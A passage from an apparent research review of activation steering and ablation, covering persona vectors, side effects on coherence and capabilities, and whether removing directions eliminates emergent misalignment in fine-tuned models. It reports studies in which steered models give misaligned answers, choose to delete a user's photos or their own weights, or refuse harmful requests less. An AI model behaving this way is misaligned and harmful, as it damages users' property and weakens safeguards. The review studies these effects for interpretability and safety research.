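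Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples used to make each vector, and their results illustrate the problem with raw coefficients. For the vegan persona, both the best coefficient and the coefficient at which the text collapsed were higher for vectors made from more examples. Bas and Novak conclude that more data produces a steadier vector that tolerates stronger steering. But they also report that the raw difference between the two averages shrank as the number of examples grew. If the coefficient multiplied that difference, the same coefficient gave a smaller dose with more data, which would raise the best coefficient even if the vector's direction had not improved.

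Bas and Novak also compared steering with simply telling the same model to play the part.

| Type of behaviour | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Named people | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They infer that steering can change how a model tends to behave but does not easily supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. This is plausible, since playing Marie Curie convincingly takes facts about her life and work as well as her manner. But steered answers had a mean coherence of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and a mean relevance of 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. A judge may still rate rambling text as neurotic or extraverted, but is unlikely to mistake it for Marie Curie. The low coherence and relevance could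 therefore explain some of the difference between steering's results for traits and for people.

The results for personality traits are also hard to reconcile with the curves, in which archetypes peaked higher than personality traits. The means for coherence and relevance cover all trials, so they may mix usable doses with unusable ones. They don't show how coherent the model was at the best dose for each behaviour.

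Steering raised hallucination scores more than 60 points above those from prompting, and Bas and Novak take this as a sign that hallucination is easy to induce. But strong steering in almost any direction may damage the model and make it produce confused, unfounded statements. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports that hallucination rose both when the steering vector was added and when it was subtracted, which makes this explanation more credible.

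### How dropping incoherent responses changes the curve

Researchers often exclude responses that a judge cannot score or that fail a coherence test, which can reverse the shape of a curve. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 responses at each of three doses and counts the coherent ones that show the trait.

| Dose | Coherent responses | Of these, showing the trait | Rate among all 1,000 | Rate among coherent responses |
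|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 980 | 200 | 20% | 20.4% |
| Medium | 600 | 300 | 30% | 50% |
| High | 50 | 40 | 4% | 80% |

As the dose increases, the trait's rate among all responses rises and then falls, while its rate among coherent responses keeps rising. The high dose therefore looks best if only coherent responses are counted, although it made 95 per cent of responses incoherent. The rate among all responses measures how often steering produces a usable response with the trait. The other rate measures how common the trait is among coherent responses, which may not be a fair sample. The 50 coherent responses at the high dose might come from questions where the trait fits easily, in which case their 80 per cent rate would partly reflect the questions.

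Counting the trait in incoherent responses can distort the curve in a different way. If the judge also found flattery in 500 of the 950 incoherent responses at the high dose, the overall rate would be 54 per cent, and the curve would rise again. Reporting both rates and the number of coherent responses lets readers tell these patterns apart.

If a few responses must be excluded, it is better to drop them in matched sets. *How Far Can You Steer?* grouped the subtracted, unsteered and added answers to each prompt, and discarded the whole group if any answer failed to finish. This removed 12 of 288 groups, all from Llama 3.1 8B, and kept the prompts the same across the three conditions. The results still leave out the cases where steering did the most damage.

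### Comparing methods at equal coherence

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared steering methods at the same coherence. For each method, they searched for doses that brought the judge's average coherence score close to a target, then estimated the trait score at the target by interpolation. For example, if a method scores 40 for the trait at a coherence of 84 and 60 at a coherence of 76, its estimated trait score at a target coherence of 80 is 50.

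The two targets were a coherence of 80 and the coherence each model had when a prompt told it to show the trait. The traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Each cell below gives the average trait score at a coherence of 80, then at the prompted coherence.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 46.1 / 28.9 | 49.8 / 30.2 | 74.8 / 34.8 |
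| Trained vector with a fixed dose, one layer | 79.3 / 57.4 | 89.0 / 50.1 | 71.6 / 48.8 |
| Trained vector with a dose set for each token, one layer | 91.1 / 66.8 | 98.8 / 74.7 | 83.3 / 60.9 |
| Trained vectors with a dose set for each token, all layers | 98.6 / 92.5 | 99.2 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 83.9 |
| Prompt | – / 91.5 | – / 95.7 | – / 71.6 |

The choice of target coherence can determine which method scores higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, a trained vector with a separate dose for each token scored 98.8 at a coherence of 80, compared with 95.7 for the prompt. At the prompt's own coherence, the trained vector scored only 74.7, and the ordinary difference of averages scored 30.2. Bas and Novak used this last kind of vector in the same model, so their narrow win for steering on personality traits might well disappear at equal coherence. However, Heyman and Vandeputte tested different traits, so their results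 can't confirm this.

When its outputs were as coherent as prompted ones, the best steering method scored slightly higher than prompting in the two Llama models and about 12 points higher in Qwen. This is mainly evidence about control. Heyman and Vandeputte trained the method to reproduce the activations that a successful prompt creates, using a vector at every layer and a dose that varies by token, so its success doesn't show that the ordinary steering vector captures the trait. The ordinary vector could have captured the trait and still scored low, since adding the same amount to every token may do unnecessary damage.

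Methods with the same average coherence can also produce different kinds of text. If one method always scores 80 and another scores 100 on four-fifths of its responses and 0 on the rest, both average 80, but the second produces gibberish a fifth of the time. When the trait is hallucination, the trait and coherence scores also overlap, because the coherence judge's instructions reserve the top mark for answers with no hallucinations. A model that shows the trait may therefore lose coherence points.

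## What else changes when a persona is steered?

Steering can make a response less coherent, but it can also change it in other unintended ways. Suppose adding a "kindness" vector makes a chatbot's answers kinder, but also longer, more cautious and less accurate. The vector may have disrupted the model's processing in general, causing it to ramble, hedge and make mistakes. Or it may mainly lengthen the answers, and the judge model may give longer answers higher scores for kindness. A third possibility is that the vector moved the model towards a whole character, such as a gentle nurse who is patient and careful as well as kind, and only this would support a claim about a persona.

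The pattern of off-target effects can help tell these explanations apart. If steering disturbs the model in a general way, similar effects should appear when the researcher adds a random vector of the same size or subtracts the kindness vector. If steering brings out a character, the changes should belong together, differ from those of other characters, and reverse when the researcher subtracts the vector. If answer length is responsible, the difference in kindness should shrink when the researcher compares answers of equal length.

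### Other traits

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others. They tried to steer 67 behaviours, including initiative, empathy and the detection of harmful intent, in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Steering reliably changed 47 to 52 of them, depending on the model. For each of these, they collected responses to 96 prompts at five steering strengths that left the text intact. A judge model then scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

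Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of strengths, but some were much larger: in Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so general disturbance is an unlikely cause, although this control was small.

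A single pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance in side effects. Steered models either elaborated more, with more initiative, explanation and guidance, or became terser. Yap's five vectors, which all mainly made an agent act without asking, may be a similar case. If a kindness vector also makes a model more thorough and forthcoming, those changes may be poor evidence of a kind character, because many unrelated vectors may produce them too. About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed the shared pattern, so some side effects are more specific.

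In unsteered responses, the strongest pattern accounted for only 8.6 to 10.0 per cent of the variance. The behaviours evidently don't rise and fall together in ordinary use as they do under steering. But these responses all came from the default persona, so they can't show how traits vary from one character to another.

The side effects were also often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. If two traits belonged to one disposition and each vector simply strengthened it, steering towards either trait should increase both.

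This asymmetry limits what a researcher can infer from the angle between two vectors, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. In Ong and colleagues' data, cosine similarity explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made vectors for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait and found that the "nervous" and "careless" vectors had a positive cosine similarity. They suggest that text about anxious people often describes them as inattentive or clumsy. The similarity makes it plausible that steering towards nervousness would make a model careless, but only a steering test can show whether it does.

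Feng and colleagues tested such overlaps by steering and report that the side effects were predictable and did not prevent them from combining vectors. For example, subtracting the "compassionate" vector from the "outgoing" one kept the model extraverted while making it less agreeable. They call the traits causally independent. Since steering one trait still affected others, they presumably mean that a researcher can adjust the traits separately.

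If the "nervous" vector increased carelessness, that could also be because the model was playing a jittery person who makes mistakes, or because steering itself had made its answers worse. Steering with the "calm" vector at the same dose could help distinguish these explanations. Carelessness scored only 2.8 out of 100 without steering, so it could hardly fall, but if it rose under the calm vector too, that would suggest steering itself was making the answers worse.

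### Writing style and three attention heads

A judge model infers a trait from text, so a change in style can alter the score even if nothing else about the character changes. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) found that prompts for an outgoing or engaging manner usually produced longer responses, while a prompt for efficiency usually produced shorter ones. It also found that longer responses tended to win comparisons of friendliness and empathy.

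A steering vector made from friendly and unfriendly responses will probably contain some of this difference in length. Correcting for length is a useful check, and Ong and colleagues found that length accounted for at most 19 per cent of the effects they measured. But the correction can remove too much, because friendly people may have more to say. If kindness disappears when a researcher compares answers of equal length, the vector might have changed only the length, or the model might have expressed kindness by writing more.

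In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for where in the model persona and style arise. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding a vector to the residual stream. The researchers calculated a persona vector for each head's output, again as a difference of averages, and measured how much it contributed to the persona vector for the whole attention layer. They did this in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a "loser" persona marked by chronic helplessness.

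In each model, the same three attention heads in one layer contributed most to all six traits. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. Steering any of them alone raised trait scores, though the most effective head varied with the trait.

Izawa and colleagues also tested whether the model needed such heads to follow a prompt asking for the trait. Zeroing the outputs of the main contributing heads in three of Qwen's layers sharply reduced the trait, whereas removing random heads did not. Coherence and general knowledge stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the heads help to produce a prompted persona. But the test removed heads from layers 15, 19 and 20, not just the three in layer 20, so the persona is probably less localised than "three heads" suggests. The researchers also found heads of this kind in two larger models, where they were spread over several layers.

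Steering only the three heads usually did less damage than steering the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues compared the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the score was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the usual vector added after the MLP. They tested both strengthening and suppressing each of six traits, for 12 tests per model. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 tests in Qwen and 9 in Llama. The exceptions in Llama were the tests that strengthened evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

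If a narrower intervention produces the same trait with less incoherence, the extra incoherence was not part of the trait. Izawa and colleagues attribute it to unrelated information in the residual stream, some of which the usual vector can pick up. A vector for a single attention head contains only that head's output.

The result does not settle whether the heads control persona or style. The same heads were involved in traits as different as evil and humour, so they are very unlikely to represent a single character. They might adjust the manner of speaking in general, or pass on the system prompt's instructions about how to behave, since the vectors came from responses to contrasting system prompts. Removing the heads in layer 20 did not lower scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, so the model does not need them to follow instructions in general. They could still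 have a special role in following descriptions of character.

### Capabilities and safety behaviour

Benchmark scores are a common check for general damage from steering, but they can miss much of it. Izawa and colleagues measured scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while increasing the steering strength. For every trait except hallucination, scores fell by no more than 0.5 per cent, even at strengths where open-ended answers had become incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, declined modestly, but only after coherence had collapsed. An MMLU answer takes only one token, while the disturbance from steering can build up over the many tokens of an open-ended answer.

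Steering can also lower a model's test scores while its text stays mostly coherent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to conceal its own failures or to dismiss a user's feelings, then steered it towards honesty or compassion. They chose steering strengths that kept at least 90 per cent of normal coherence, but ordinary steering still lowered scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, and on two tests of open-ended answers. It also made the model repeat itself more over long conversations. A researcher who checks only coherence or only a knowledge test could wrongly conclude that steering changed nothing except the trait.

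Herbster and colleagues reduced the side effects by steering only where it seemed necessary. One of their methods sets a threshold between the projections of honest and dishonest activations, and moves any projection below the threshold to the same distance above it. If the threshold is 4, a projection of 1 becomes 7, a projection of 3.5 becomes 4.5, and a projection of 5 stays the same. This method restored honesty and compassion and preserved capabilities best, so the capability loss under ordinary steering was mostly not caused by making the model honest or compassionate.

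Another of their methods raises every projection below the threshold to a fixed target. This did lower Llama's capabilities when they steered towards honesty, because ordinary benchmark questions also projected near or below the honesty threshold. The researchers had placed the threshold between truthful and deceptive answers, so it did not mark where neutral text would lie. A low projection on an "honesty" direction therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is dishonest.

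Steering can also change the quality of an answer in ways that don't fit the intended character. *Persona Matters* (2026) steered models while they wrote short answers, which a judge model then graded. In Qwen3 4B, steering towards the opposite of each of seven traits lowered quality, and "serious" and "factual" were among the opposites that lowered it most. We would not expect a serious, factual writer to do worse, so the drop looks more like a disturbance to the model than an effect of the character. On a normalised scale, the average change under positive steering was 0.172 in this model and 0.021 in Qwen3 32B. Larger models may be more robust, or the steering may have been relatively weaker in the larger model. Steering affected answers about literature much more than answers to factual science questions.

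*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest comparison of methods, testing 23 of them on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with a benchmark called SteerScope. The benchmark measures how clearly a response expresses the target concept, along with fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Side effects generally grew as steering became more effective. No activation steering method expressed the target better than a well-written prompt without causing greater side effects overall.

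This result qualifies the one from Heyman and Vandeputte, whose best method slightly outperformed prompting at equal coherence. When Yang and colleagues tested that method on the 9B model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures. An advantage at equal coherence can therefore disappear when the comparison includes more kinds of side effect, though the two studies also used different models and targets. The SteerScope targets came from a list of sparse-autoencoder features, most of which are not personality traits.

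Steering's side effects on safety vary considerably between models. *SteeringSafety* (2025), an earlier benchmark, found little change in reasoning and the largest side effects in social behaviour and moral or political judgement, where changes exceeded 10 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and were about 5 per cent in the other models. Steering for hallucination moved political views in opposite directions in different models, so the political change is unlikely to be part of a general disposition to make things up. Ong and colleagues note that steering towards harmless compliance or a particular output style can also weaken a model's refusals.

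### Do choices change along with words?

A steered model might sound generous without acting generously. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested this with games that economists use to study cooperation. In the Dictator Game, for example, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. The researchers made an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B from answers to 50 moral dilemmas. They then recorded a judge model's rating of altruism, the projection of the response's activations onto the vector, and the model's choice in the game. They repeated the experiment with a vector for forgiveness.

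| Intervention | Judged trait | Projection | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for altruism | Rose | Rose | More generous |
| Prompt for self-interest | Similar to no prompt | Similar to no prompt | Self-interested, as with no prompt |
| Altruism vector added, strength up to 3 | Rose | Not reported | More generous |
| Altruism vector subtracted, strength above 2 | No clear rise | Not reported | More generous in two games |
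| Forgiveness vector added | Rose in every game | Not reported | Less forgiving in several games |

All three measures agreed when a prompt asked for altruism. Sun and Zhang report projections only for prompted responses, so their steering experiments compare only what the model says with what it chooses. Measuring the projection at the steered layer would have added little information anyway, because adding the vector automatically raises the projection.

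At a strength of 3, the altruism vector raised the model's average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to $55. The model's reasons changed too. It used the word "utility" 1.5 times per response with the vector subtracted at this strength and 0.02 times with it added, while "kind" became much more common. A vector that only added warm words would not obviously have raised the gift, so the increase is better evidence of a broader disposition than ratings alone.

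At higher strengths, words changed more than actions. In a game about making amends for a loss, the altruism rating tripled between strengths of 0 and 5, but the payment rose by only half. Subtracting the vector at strengths above 2 increased offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games, without a matching rise in the ratings. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, so a larger offer may be self-interested. That explanation doesn't work for the Dictator Game, where the other player can't reject the offer, so the vector evidently isn't a simple scale from selfish to generous.

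The forgiveness vector produced the sharpest disagreement between the judge's ratings and the model's behavior. In the Trust Game, the model can send money to a player who previously kept everything. The money triples, and the other player decides how much to return. As Sun and Zhang increased the steering, the judge rated the responses as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It talked about "rebuilding confidence" and proposed cautious sums of around $30. They conclude that a model can sound more forgiving without acting more forgivingly. However, the unsteered model often mentioned the potential gain from investing, so the steered model may have sent less partly because it was less interested in profit.

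Sun and Zhang also asked whether a vector for the model's own altruism changes what the model expects of others. They made a separate vector for expecting altruism and asked the model to predict the other player's choices. The expectation vector moved these predictions further, and more often in the intended direction, than the altruism vector. So the altruism vector did more than make everyone in the text seem kinder, although the two vectors overlapped.

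Even a large and specific change in choices can be hard to interpret as a change of character. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a direction from 25 open models by comparing sentences about pain with control sentences. When they added this direction while a model continued a neutral text, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, the speaker described feelings of failure and worthlessness. They then had a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B choose between pairs of buttons with described effects. The table shows the percentage of times it chose the first option when they added different directions of the same size.

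| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |
| Agree with a false claim, or correct it | 0 | 11 | 15 | 13 | 3 |
| Give a low-effort answer, or a thorough one | 3 | 10 | 14 | 5 | 15 |

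General disturbance to the model doesn't explain the destructive choices well. In a further test with 100 random directions, at most five matched the pain direction on any one of four destructive choices. The steered model also answered factual questions as accurately as it did without steering.

Yet the model's choices did not fit a character who is in pain and wants it to stop. When one button offered relief with no downside and the other did nothing, steering reduced how often the model chose relief from 86 to 56 per cent. Its choices didn't show a consistent wish to do harm either. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52 per cent of prompts. At 1.5 times the steering strength, its choices depended on which button was listed first. The direction had a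 specific effect on what the model chose, but what it said about suffering did not explain those choices.

### What a steered self-description shows

A model's answer to "Who are you?" depends on which speaker the text and the activations imply. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a steered Qwen claimed to be Evelyn Carter, which shows that a vector can change the implied speaker. The claim is not independent evidence that the network has a self it can inspect and report on.

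Claims of authorship raise the same problem. In earlier work, Ackerman and Panickssery steered Llama 3 to claim or disown text. A steered claim is poor evidence of who wrote a passage, because the vector can change the model's answer without changing who the author is. Their result is evidence about what controls such claims.

Tagliabue and colleagues had found that projections onto the pain direction were higher when a user insulted or mistreated the model than when users described their own suffering. This difference could reflect something about the network, the Assistant persona, a character the model is playing, or whoever is due to speak next. To separate these possibilities, they varied who was speaking in 420 short conversations, without steering the model. The table shows the gap between the average projections for mistreatment and for the other speaker's suffering, in standard deviations.

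| Who is about to speak | Gap |
|---|---|
| The assistant, in an ordinary chat | 1.07 |
| The user, with the roles swapped | 0.98 |
| A speaker with no stated identity | 1.07 |
| A speaker with the model's own name | 1.29 |
| Marie Curie | 1.25 |
| A talking teapot | 1.27 |
| A masochist | 1.17 |
| The assistant, when the lines belong to characters in a user's book | 0.55 |

The gap hardly depended on the assigned character, and it remained when the user was about to reply. It shrank when the lines came from a book and nobody was addressing the model. These results are consistent with the direction tracking whoever is about to speak, and they count against it belonging only to the Assistant's side of a chat. The smaller gap in fiction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fictional frame may have reduced differences in general. In unscaled projections, the gap fell to 22% of its usual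 size along the pain direction and to 14% along random directions. The random directions had small gaps to begin with, so their ratio is less reliable.

Tagliabue and colleagues don't consider any of these identity tests conclusive. Each character came from a single exchange in which one speaker asked "Who are you?" and the other gave a name, and the models often didn't stay in character. Among the post-trained models, a judge model classified only 38 per cent of the teapot's replies and 22 per cent of the masochist's as clearly in character. Many others were ambiguous or garbled, and the classifications depended heavily on the judge's instructions. The direction may respond in the same way for every character, or the models may not have adopted the characters. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models to assign identities more firmly.

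## Does the trait disappear when the direction is removed?

Steering can show that adding a direction is enough to produce a trait, but ablation, which removes the direction, tests whether the trait depends on it. If adding a direction causes flattery through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, removing that direction will leave the model's ordinary flattery unchanged.

Claims about a model's identity concern what it does when nobody steers it, so they need to be tested by removing the direction. If a direction carries the default persona's sycophancy, removing it should make the unsteered model flatter people less. The model must also show the trait without being told to, because otherwise there is nothing to remove. Izawa and colleagues tested removal only on personas that a system prompt had asked for. Models with emergent misalignment offer a better test because they misbehave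 without instructions.

### When removal changes too little

A trait can survive the removal of a direction that normally helps to produce it. Suppose that two coordinates in the toy model can each produce flattery, and the later layers use whichever is larger:

flattery = 2 × max(a, c)

If a and c are both 1, flattery is 2. Setting either one to 0 leaves flattery at 2, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Setting both to 0 removes the flattery.

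Real models have backups of this kind. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that when researchers ablate one attention head, later parts of the model often compensate for some of the damage, though the amount is noisy and varies between heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied eight known backup heads among the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone barely separated the backups from the rest (AUC 0.60, where 0.5 is chance), but ranking them by how much their importance grew after the removal of three primary heads worked well (AUC 0.94).

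Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this apparent repair is not a reaction to the damage. Suppose coordinate a adds 2a to flattery and a later component always subtracts 0.8a, so flattery is 1.2a. Removing a when it equals 1 lowers flattery by 1.2 rather than 2, because the later component's output rises from −0.8 to 0. That rise looks like a backup switching on, but the component is still subtracting 0.8a, and a is now 0.

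To distinguish a backup from a counterweight, Ahmad and colleagues reduced a signal in steps while four models judged statements true or false. A backup should stay flat and then jump when it switches on, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. Of 81 later directions, 68 changed roughly in proportion, and 52 of those were counterweights. The pattern held only within the signal's natural range, and the task had a one-word answer, so it may not describe how models maintain a persona over a long reply.

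In either case, a small effect from removing one direction doesn't show that the model wasn't using it. A researcher could look for a backup by extracting a new vector for the trait from the ablated model and removing that one too.

### When removal changes too much

A large effect can also mislead, because ablation sets the projection to zero rather than to its usual value without the trait. In the earlier example, the average projection was 7.8 with the trait and 2.8 without it, so ablation moves a typical response with the trait by 7.8, although the natural gap is only 5. Ahmad and colleagues make the general point that the data determine how large a change each ablation makes. Setting the projection to 2.8 would be a fairer test of what the model does without the trait.

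Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Ablation deletes information that later layers need, and the replacement value can also give those layers false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. They tested GPT-2 Small on completing a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeroing and 33.0 per cent as much as substituting the average. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing or averaging therefore came from the replacement value. The components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and removing a single direction probably causes less spoofing.

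Unnatural activations can also trigger pathways that a network doesn't normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the later layers don't respond to the difference. But they also constructed artificial cases in which an intervention produced the expected behaviour through a normally dormant pathway. They did not show that this happens with personas, but a successful intervention alone can't rule it out.

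Finally, the direction might carry a general ability that the trait depends on, such as speaking in character. A model that loses this ability will stop sounding evil, but it will also be unable to sound like a pirate. The attention heads that Izawa and colleagues identified may have had a general role of this kind, since the same ones contributed to all six traits. A random control doesn't rule this out, because a random direction is unlikely to carry such an ability. The researcher also has to check whether the ablated model can still show other traits and write a villain on request.

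In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tried to separate a model's tendency to misbehave from its ability to depict a bad author. Nadaf took a direction for the tendency, subtracted the part it shared with the ability, and edited the model's weights to remove the rest. The ability fell at least as much as the tendency, although the test was too weak to show that the two are inseparable.

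### One misalignment direction or several?

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported the best-known removal result for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned copies of one model on different sets of bad advice and extracted a direction from each by subtracting average activations. According to Nadaf, the directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut that model's rate of misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 per cent, and removing it at a single layer cut the rate to 4 per cent. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90 and 78 per cent.

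This is strong evidence that the models misbehaved by similar means, as they would if fine-tuning had brought out the same bad character in each. But the models all started from the same checkpoint, and a shared habit of giving reckless advice could also explain the result. Soligo and colleagues noted that removing one direction successfully does not rule out a representation with several dimensions.

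In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that emergent misalignment generally involves the same direction. They extracted directions from versions of Qwen 2.5 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B trained on more varied data, including insecure code and unpopular aesthetic preferences. They also rewrote some of the data as code while keeping its content.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
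|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Models trained on conversational data had similar directions even when the topics differed, but changing the format to code sharply reduced the similarity. Soligo and colleagues may therefore have found high similarities partly because all their datasets consisted of advice.

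Li and colleagues then ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing the model's own direction cut the rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 per cent.

Ablation may have increased misalignment because it sets the projection to 0 whether the projection was positive or negative. If the medical model's activations projected to −3 along the insecure-code direction, removing that component would be the same as adding 3 units of the direction, which would move the model towards the misaligned end. The increase could also have come from a general disturbance to the model, but the comparison didn't include a random direction to test this.

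The result is good evidence that no single direction can be removed to eliminate all emergent misalignment. It is weaker evidence against a common persona, because models might reach a similar character along different directions. The insecure-code direction might also largely reflect a habit of writing code. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports code or code-like text in 37 to 66 per cent of answers to non-coding prompts from four small models fine-tuned on insecure code. If the Olmo model did the same, an average over its misaligned answers would capture some of that habit along with any bad character.

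The two findings are compatible if models trained on similar data share a direction and models trained on very different data do not. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, similarly conclude from experiments on Qwen 2.5 models that the persona is partly shared rather than a single universal axis. Ablating one model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 21 to 10 per cent.

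#### How much of the misbehaviour does a direction carry?

In a harder test, Nadaf extracted a subspace, a small set of directions, from Qwen 2.5 14B before any fine-tuning on bad data. The subspace captures the main differences in the model's activations when it read the same responses after descriptions of a reckless speaker and after descriptions of a cautious one. Removing this subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated 36 per cent of the misalignment (95 per cent confidence interval: 17 to 52 per cent), while removing a random subspace had almost no effect. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment far more, but that tests whether the trait forms rather than whether an existing trait disappears.

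Nadaf's figure of 36 per cent and Soligo and colleagues' near-total removal don't necessarily conflict. Nadaf intervened on three layers instead of all of them, and used different evaluation questions. Soligo and colleagues also took their direction from a misaligned model, so it could include changes that fine-tuning introduced. Nadaf's result suggests that structure present before fine-tuning accounts for about a third of the behaviour. The rest could arise through other routes, or the intervention could have been too weak to remove it.

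Nadaf also edited a model's weights to stop certain components from writing into the subspace. Steering still began to bring out misalignment at the same dose as before, and about 97 per cent of the structure extracted after the edit lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear. A low rate of misbehaviour after such an edit would therefore be poor evidence that the underlying structure was gone.

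#### Do the models use the same components?

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* looked for attention heads shared by three versions of Qwen 2.5 3B. For each version, it ranked 368 heads by how far their outputs moved the original model towards that version's misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three versions. The study then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those the original model would have produced. This avoids setting the outputs to zero, which is an arbitrary value.

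| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Five selected heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall, so damage to the text doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the three shared heads in one version with those from another, the replacements had 59 to 119 per cent as much effect on the preference for misaligned answers as the original outputs. This is evidence that the versions share machinery as well as a direction. But the versions all started from the same model, all the training data consisted of advice, and the replacement test used only nine prompts. The study also did not include a model trained on insecure code, the case in which Li and colleagues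 found that the directions diverged.

Evidence for a persona shared across model families is weaker still. Syed subtracted misalignment directions in four families and counted answers containing code. Subtracting a model's own direction removed code from between 21 and 51 of 115 answers, and clearly outperformed the controls in three of the four families. Syed then mapped directions linearly from one family to another. Six of the 12 mapped directions reduced the count by between 13 and 46, but random or orthogonal directions worked about as well, so these reductions are not good evidence of a common misalignment direction.

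### Removing the axis from pleasant to unpleasant

The result of a removal experiment also depends on what the researcher measures afterwards. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) looked for a direction for valence, meaning how positive or negative a text feels. Radwan collected about 50 short passages for each of nine categories (eight emotions and neutral), averaged the activations within each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. Radwan then ablated that direction at every layer and token while three models read sentences labelled positive or negative.

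| Model | Accuracy before removal | After removing the valence axis | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.0% | 82.5% | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 37.2 |

Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average. Radwan reports that the effect in Qwen3 8B was 196 standard deviations above the random results, but estimated that standard deviation from only three random directions.

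These accuracies measure a probe that Radwan trained on the unaltered activations, not the models' own answers. In the toy model, flattery depends only on a, so removing b would not change it, but a probe that reads only b would fail. The fall in accuracy shows that the probe relied on the valence axis, but the language model might still judge the sentences correctly.

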